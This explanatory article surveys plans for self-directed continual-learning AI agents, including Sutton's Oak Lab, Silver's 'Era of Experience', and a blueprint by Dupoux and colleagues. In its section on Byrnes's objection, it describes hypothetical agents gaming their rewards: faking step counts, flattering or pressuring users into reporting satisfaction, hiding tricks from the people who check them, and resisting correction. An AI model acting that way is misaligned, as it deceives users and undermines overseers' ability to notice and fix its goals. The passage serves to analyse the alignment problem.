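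Dohare and colleagues conclude that lasting learning requires a random component in addition to backpropagation, but their own results are less clear. L2 regularisation, a common technique that pulls all the weights slightly towards 0 at each update, was enough to keep the network improving over 5,000 pairs of photographs without any random replacements. It also helped the ant. But the standard system in the test with 100 categories already used L2 regularisation and still lost plasticity. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) cites several competing explanations of the problem, including the curvature of the function that training minimises, so researchers have not settled on a cause.

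These experiments also involved a good deal of human help. The photographs had labels, and in the main test the program reset the network's output layer whenever a new pair began. The researchers chose the replacement rate and minimum age by trying several values. In reinforcement learning, continual backpropagation was so sensitive to its settings that the researchers reported results for it only in combination with L2 regularisation. A learner that runs for years would not get a second attempt with better settings.

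### A separate step size for each weight

Sutton told Sequoia Capital that catastrophic forgetting is also "totally curable". The experiments on plasticity are not evidence for this, because they were not designed to measure forgetting. Nobody checked whether the network in the photograph-pair test still recognised earlier categories, such as cats, and the network in the 100-category test kept training on the old ones.

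To prevent forgetting, he proposes that the network learn a separate step size for each weight. Suppose a program predicts how many customers a shop will have. It has learned that Saturdays bring 50 extra customers, which has been true for years, and that rain keeps 20 away, which changed when the shop put up an awning. On a rainy Saturday, 10 more customers come than it predicted. With a shared step size of 0.5, the program adds 5 to both weights and spoils its good estimate for Saturdays. If it has learned a step size of 0.01 for Saturdays and 0.5 for rain, it adds only 0.1 to the Saturday weight and 5 to the rain weight.

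In 1992, Sutton published IDBD, a method for learning such step sizes. When successive corrections push a weight in the same direction, its steps were too small, so IDBD enlarges them. It shrinks them when the corrections keep reversing, which means the steps were too large. In Sutton's test, only five of the program's 20 inputs mattered, and from time to time one of the five reversed its effect. IDBD learned to make large changes to the weights for the relevant inputs and almost none to the others, which cut the error to less than half of what the best single step size achieved.

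That test used a linear predictor. The problem is much harder in a deep network, because the right step size for one weight depends on all the other weights. In 2024, Javed, Arsalan Sharifnassab and Sutton combined learned step sizes with temporal-difference learning in a method called SwiftTD, which predicted rewards in Atari games better than the older methods they compared it with. This result doesn't show that an agent could remember French while learning Spanish, which is a much harder task.

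Oak Lab also wants its agent to learn without storing or replaying its experience, whereas MuZero and DreamerV3 did both. This looks more realistic than it used to. In 2024, Mohamed Elsayed, Gautham Vasan and Rupam Mahmood, also at the University of Alberta, trained agents that learned from each moment of experience once and then discarded it. On Atari games and simulated robots, these agents learned about as well as some established methods that train on batches.

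Nobody has put these pieces together. The agent Oak Lab wants would have to keep learning new things, retain old ones and invent its own skills, all from one stream of experience and without an engineer to adjust it. Sutton claims only "a vision and inklings" of how to do this. No one had publicly demonstrated the whole cycle by early October 2026, less than three months after the laboratory opened.

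The power target is even further away. Javed concedes that 20 watts is impossible today, because just storing a trillion numbers in memory would probably use more. Sutton calculates that if computers keep doubling in efficiency every 18 months, they will improve about a hundredfold in ten years, so the right algorithm would need to run on 2,000 watts now. Javed believes it could use less, but he has no such system to show. He also expects early versions to perform worse than existing AI, and he thinks this is why large companies don't pursue the idea. If he is right about the early versions, poor results in the next few years would be weak evidence against the plan.

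Javed's algorithms also can't simply fix an existing language model. He says a company would have to train a new model with them from the beginning, because the algorithms learn how to learn while they acquire knowledge.

### Silver and the Era of Experience

In their April 2025 essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience", Silver and Sutton argued that AI had nearly exhausted high-quality human data, and that further progress would come from agents that learn mainly from the results of their own actions. These agents would learn from streams of experience lasting months or years, unlike a chatbot that answers one question at a time. They would use sensors, computers and laboratory equipment as well as conversation. Their rewards would come from the world, and they might learn to reason in ways that don't resemble human thought.

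One of their examples was AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that proves mathematical theorems in a formal language. It began with about 100,000 human-written proofs, then generated 100 million more through its own practice, with a computer checking each step. This shows that a program can generate far more data from experience than people gave it. But mathematics, like Go, gives the learner exact rules and feedback, and even AlphaProof began with human examples.

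Silver soon left DeepMind to pursue the idea at his own company, Ineffable Intelligence. He wants to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence", according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that the company raised $1.1 billion at a $5 billion valuation in April 2026, the largest first funding round for any European company. In June it chose Google Cloud to provide its computing, on Nvidia's newest chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). Kahn adds that Junhyuk Oh, who led the work on DiscoRL, will run reinforcement learning there.

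Investors and well-known researchers take the plan seriously, but none of these reports describes a result, so they don't show that it works.

Silver and Sutton may now disagree about how much remains to be invented. In their 2025 essay, they wrote that existing technology, with suitable algorithms, was already a strong enough foundation. A year later, Sutton called current deep learning "weak and inefficient" and asked for "fundamentally new ideas", as quoted in The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. He and Silver also differ over where an agent should get its experience.

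### Are simulations too small?

Ineffable plans to train its agents in simulations, where they can practise quickly and fail without hurting anyone. Sutton and Javed think any simulator people build is a small world, because it contains only what its builders thought to include. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that such a world leaves out, for example, the friction and wear in a particular robot's motors and what goes on in other people's minds, including those of the investors he was talking to.

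Sonya Huang of Sequoia, which has also invested in Ineffable, objected that several companies had trained self-driving cars mostly in simulation, with good results. Javed asked how many engineers it had taken. He assumed that they had built a simulator, found on real roads that it was wrong, corrected it and tried again. If so, people were learning from the real world for the car, and the method works only for problems that justify a large team. Sutton added that something unexpected will still happen when the car drives.

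This objection is strong against plans to train finished experts in simulation, but weaker if the simulations are meant to produce good learners. DiscoRL's rule came from video games, but it also trained agents in games that weren't used to discover it. An agent could similarly practise exploring, testing guesses and recovering from mistakes in thousands of small simulated worlds, then learn the facts of the real world once it is there. No simulator would need to model a particular motor's friction, as long as the agent had learned in some of them to notice when a motor behaves oddly.

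Nobody knows yet whether such a talent for learning would carry over to the real world. Like DiscoRL's rule, the agent might come to depend on features that its training games share. Small worlds might also fail to prepare it for the situation Sutton considers typical, in which an agent can only ever model a fraction of its surroundings. Somebody could test this by putting an agent trained only in simulations into a real workplace for a year and comparing its progress with that of an agent that started there untrained. If engineers had to keep repairing the simulators to make the first agent succeed, Javed's objection would stand.

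Sutton and Javed face their own difficulty because an agent that learns in the real world has to learn in real time. The simulated ant needed three million steps to learn to walk well. At 20 steps per second, a physical robot would need over 40 hours of continuous operation without damage. Robots have learned to walk in much less time with carefully chosen help. Oak Lab would have to match their learning speed without most of that help, or let people provide it.

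### A controller in place of the engineers

Dupoux and colleagues set out to automate learning without looking for a single simple rule that could do everything. They start from the observation that children switch between several ways of learning. A toddler with a new toy may shake it at random, watch another child, listen to a parent, or sit still and imagine what the toy could do. In AI, engineers make such switches, for example from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

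The proposed agent has three parts. System A learns by observation, for example by predicting what comes next in a video. It handles large amounts of data well, but it can't control what it observes, and it has trouble distinguishing causes from coincidences. System B learns by acting and receiving rewards. It can test what causes what and discover new solutions, but it needs a huge number of attempts. Each can make up for the other's weaknesses. System A can give System B a compact description of the situation and a world model to plan with, and System B can collect better data for System A by turning the camera or picking up an object.

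System M, the controller, selects which part learns, from what and when. It doesn't process images or choose movements. It monitors a few simple signals, such as prediction errors, uncertainty, pain or low energy, and opens or closes the connections among Systems A and B, the senses, and a memory of past events. During sleep, for example, the controller would disconnect the senses and muscles and feed old memories into Systems A and B so that they continue to learn.

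For the robot in the corridor, such a controller might contain only a few rules. The robot keeps exploring while its predictions are poor but improving, and goes to the charger once they are good or whenever its battery is nearly empty. While charging, it replays the day's trips. Dupoux and colleagues suggest that System M should stay fixed throughout the agent's life, like a reflex. They acknowledge that this may seem extreme, since people pick up new ways of learning at school, but reply that even a fixed controller could direct attention to a teacher's speech or gestures and pass them to the other systems to learn from.

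The three systems are hard to start because they depend on one another. System B needs good perception to act sensibly, System A needs sensible actions to get good data, and System M needs reliable signals from both. Evolution solved this problem in animals, and Dupoux and colleagues want to copy its solution with two loops. In the inner loop, an agent learns over one simulated life. In the outer loop, a program scores that whole life with a fitness function and adjusts φ, a set of numbers that acts as a genome and sets the starting state of all three systems. People would write only the fitness function and the environments.

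The amount of computation this search needs is a serious obstacle. The outer loop gets only one data point from each whole life. Dupoux and colleagues say that the search would take millions of simulated lives, each with millions of steps of learning. Even one million lives of one million steps each would add up to a trillion steps. A computer that could simulate 1,000 steps per second, including the learning, would need more than 30 years to run them. A thousand such computers would need less than two weeks, but each life would last only about 14 hours if the agent took 20 steps per second of simulated time.

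They suggest starting with simple environments and gradually making them more varied and less predictable. They call their proposal a blueprint and think fully autonomous learners with a broad range of abilities are probably decades away. A week before the blueprint's date, Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reported that LeCun had raised $1.03 billion for a company that aims to build AI for the real world. He worked on the blueprint while at Meta, and it does not describe the company's plans.

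If the blueprint worked, it would satisfy Karpathy's demand for automatic learning better than his demand for a single, clean algorithm, because the finished agent would contain several learning methods and inherited rules for choosing among them. The outer loop could be simple, but it would need a great many simulated lives to produce one capable learner. Sutton and Javed's objection applies too, since people would have to build the simulated worlds.

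### Where the reward comes from

In all three plans, the agent needs a measure of success. Sutton's is the simplest, since he thinks any goal can be expressed as a single number that the agent tries to increase over time. In the 2021 paper "Reward is enough", Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton argued that a simple reward could lead to all the abilities we associate with intelligence, if the world were rich enough. For example, a squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger still has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and predict what other squirrels will do, so it doesn't need a separate reward for each of these abilities.

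This puts the complexity in the world rather than in the reward, as a clean algorithm requires. But the argument concerns what the best behaviour would include, and a learner may never find that behaviour. MuZero scored 0 on *Montezuma's Revenge*, even though its goal was simple. Real squirrels also inherit many rewards besides food. OaK tries to help the agent find the best behaviour through subproblems, which are intermediate goals the agent sets itself before it can reach the final one.

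Curiosity is another way to reward progress before success. In its simplest form, the agent gets an extra reward whenever its prediction is wrong, so it seeks out what it doesn't yet understand. In 2018, Yuri Burda, Harrison Edwards and colleagues at OpenAI gave an agent a bonus for screens unlike those it had seen before, and it scored about 8,000 in *Montezuma's Revenge*, more than the human tester did. Engineers could write such a rule once and use it for many tasks.

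A reward for surprise can also trap an agent. A television that shows random static is impossible to predict, so the agent could watch it forever. One remedy is to reward improvement in predictions instead. If the agent's error on the static stays at 10, it gets no reward, but if its error on a door falls from 8 to 5, it gets a reward of 3 and keeps playing with the door. Dupoux and colleagues include this kind of curiosity among the signals that System A can send to System B, though they note that few robots have used it so far. This reward also doesn't depend on whether a discovery is useful, so a robot could keep learning about doors without ever delivering the post.

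To train agents for useful work, Silver and Sutton proposed "grounded" rewards, which come from the consequences of an action. When people train a language model to write cake recipes, a judge may score a recipe after reading it. A grounded reward would depend on whether somebody baked the cake and liked it. The difference matters because a judge can only reward ideas whose value the judge already recognises.

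The world provides many possible signals, such as exam results, sales, energy use and heart rate, so the agent needs a way to choose which to pursue. The essay suggests a second neural network that combines them into a single reward based on the user's wishes. If a user asks to get fitter, this network might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and number of steps. The user would occasionally say how satisfied they were, and this feedback would adjust the network, so a small amount of human advice could direct a large amount of independent learning.

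In Dupoux and colleagues' plan, people write the fitness function for the outer loop, and evolution-like search finds the rewards that guide each agent during its life. This search could produce helpful rewards that no engineer would think of. Such rewards are also harder to control, because an agent selected for high fitness may care about something that merely accompanied fitness in the simulations. Dupoux and colleagues compare this with animals, whose urges once helped them reproduce but can also lead to addiction.

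### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, who proposed that the human brain has a "steering subsystem", replied to Silver and Sutton in April 2025 in the essay "'The Era of Experience' has an unsolved technical alignment problem". He largely agrees with them that powerful AI will learn by reinforcement, but he objects that nobody knows how to write a reward function that would give such an agent the motives its makers intended.

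The agent that is supposed to make its user fitter gets its reward from a heart-rate monitor, a step counter and the user's reports. The user hopes it will come to care about their health, but a capable learner could find easier ways to raise the numbers. It might persuade the user to strap the step counter to a dog, or flatter and pressure them into reporting satisfaction. Better sensors would make some of these tricks harder, but the agent would still look for whatever produces the reward.

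Silver and Sutton had anticipated part of this problem. They noted that people also set targets for one another and change them when somebody games the system. Since the reward depends on user feedback, they argued, people could correct a bad reward step by step. For example, if an AI were set to make as many paperclips as possible, they suggested that signs of human concern could change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. They did not claim that this would guarantee safety.

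Such corrections work as long as people notice the problem and the agent can't stop them from acting. Byrnes argues that reward gives a clever agent a reason to interfere with both. Suppose that honest work earns 6 points and a hidden trick earns 10, and that the user catches the trick one time in ten and takes away 20 points. The trick then earns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 points on average, which is still more than honest work earns. The punishment can also teach the agent to hide the trick better, because being caught only one time in twenty raises the average to 8.5 points.

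A larger penalty would remove the agent's incentive to use this particular trick, and a watchful user may be enough for an agent with modest abilities. The objection gets stronger as the agent becomes more capable than the people who check its work, and Silver's stated goal is superintelligence. Byrnes thinks a solution probably exists, since human brains also learn from reward and many people sincerely care about others. He suspects this concern for others depends on particular social rewards in the steering subsystem, which nobody yet understands well enough to copy.

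Dupoux and colleagues recognise a similar conflict between an agent's freedom to learn and people's ability to control it. They suggest that engineers should be able to inspect System M and restrict what it does. Inspection might reveal some problems that don't show in an agent's behaviour, but the blueprint leaves the details open.

An agent can learn extremely well and still pursue the wrong thing, so Byrnes's objection doesn't show that a turn-the-crank algorithm is impossible. But if people have to keep watching for tricks and rewriting the reward, they are still steering the agent's training, even if they no longer prepare its data.

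### What people would supply

| Input | OaK | Silver's plan | Plan of Dupoux and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | The real world, through a body or computer connection that people choose | Simulations that people build, and eventually the real world | Simulated worlds for many generations, then the real world |
| Reward | One signal from outside; the agent adds its own subproblems | In the 2025 essay, measured consequences, combined according to the user's wishes | A fitness function for each whole life; the outer loop shapes the rewards within it |
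| Built-in structure and knowledge | Methods for making features, subproblems, skills, models and plans | Reinforcement learning, with few public details | The general design of three systems; the outer loop sets their starting state |
| Prepared data | None intended | None intended | None intended, though the agent may watch and listen to people |
| Tuning or intervention | None intended during the agent's life; researchers still tune the separate parts | Users could correct the reward | System M replaces the engineers during a life; people make the environments harder over the generations |
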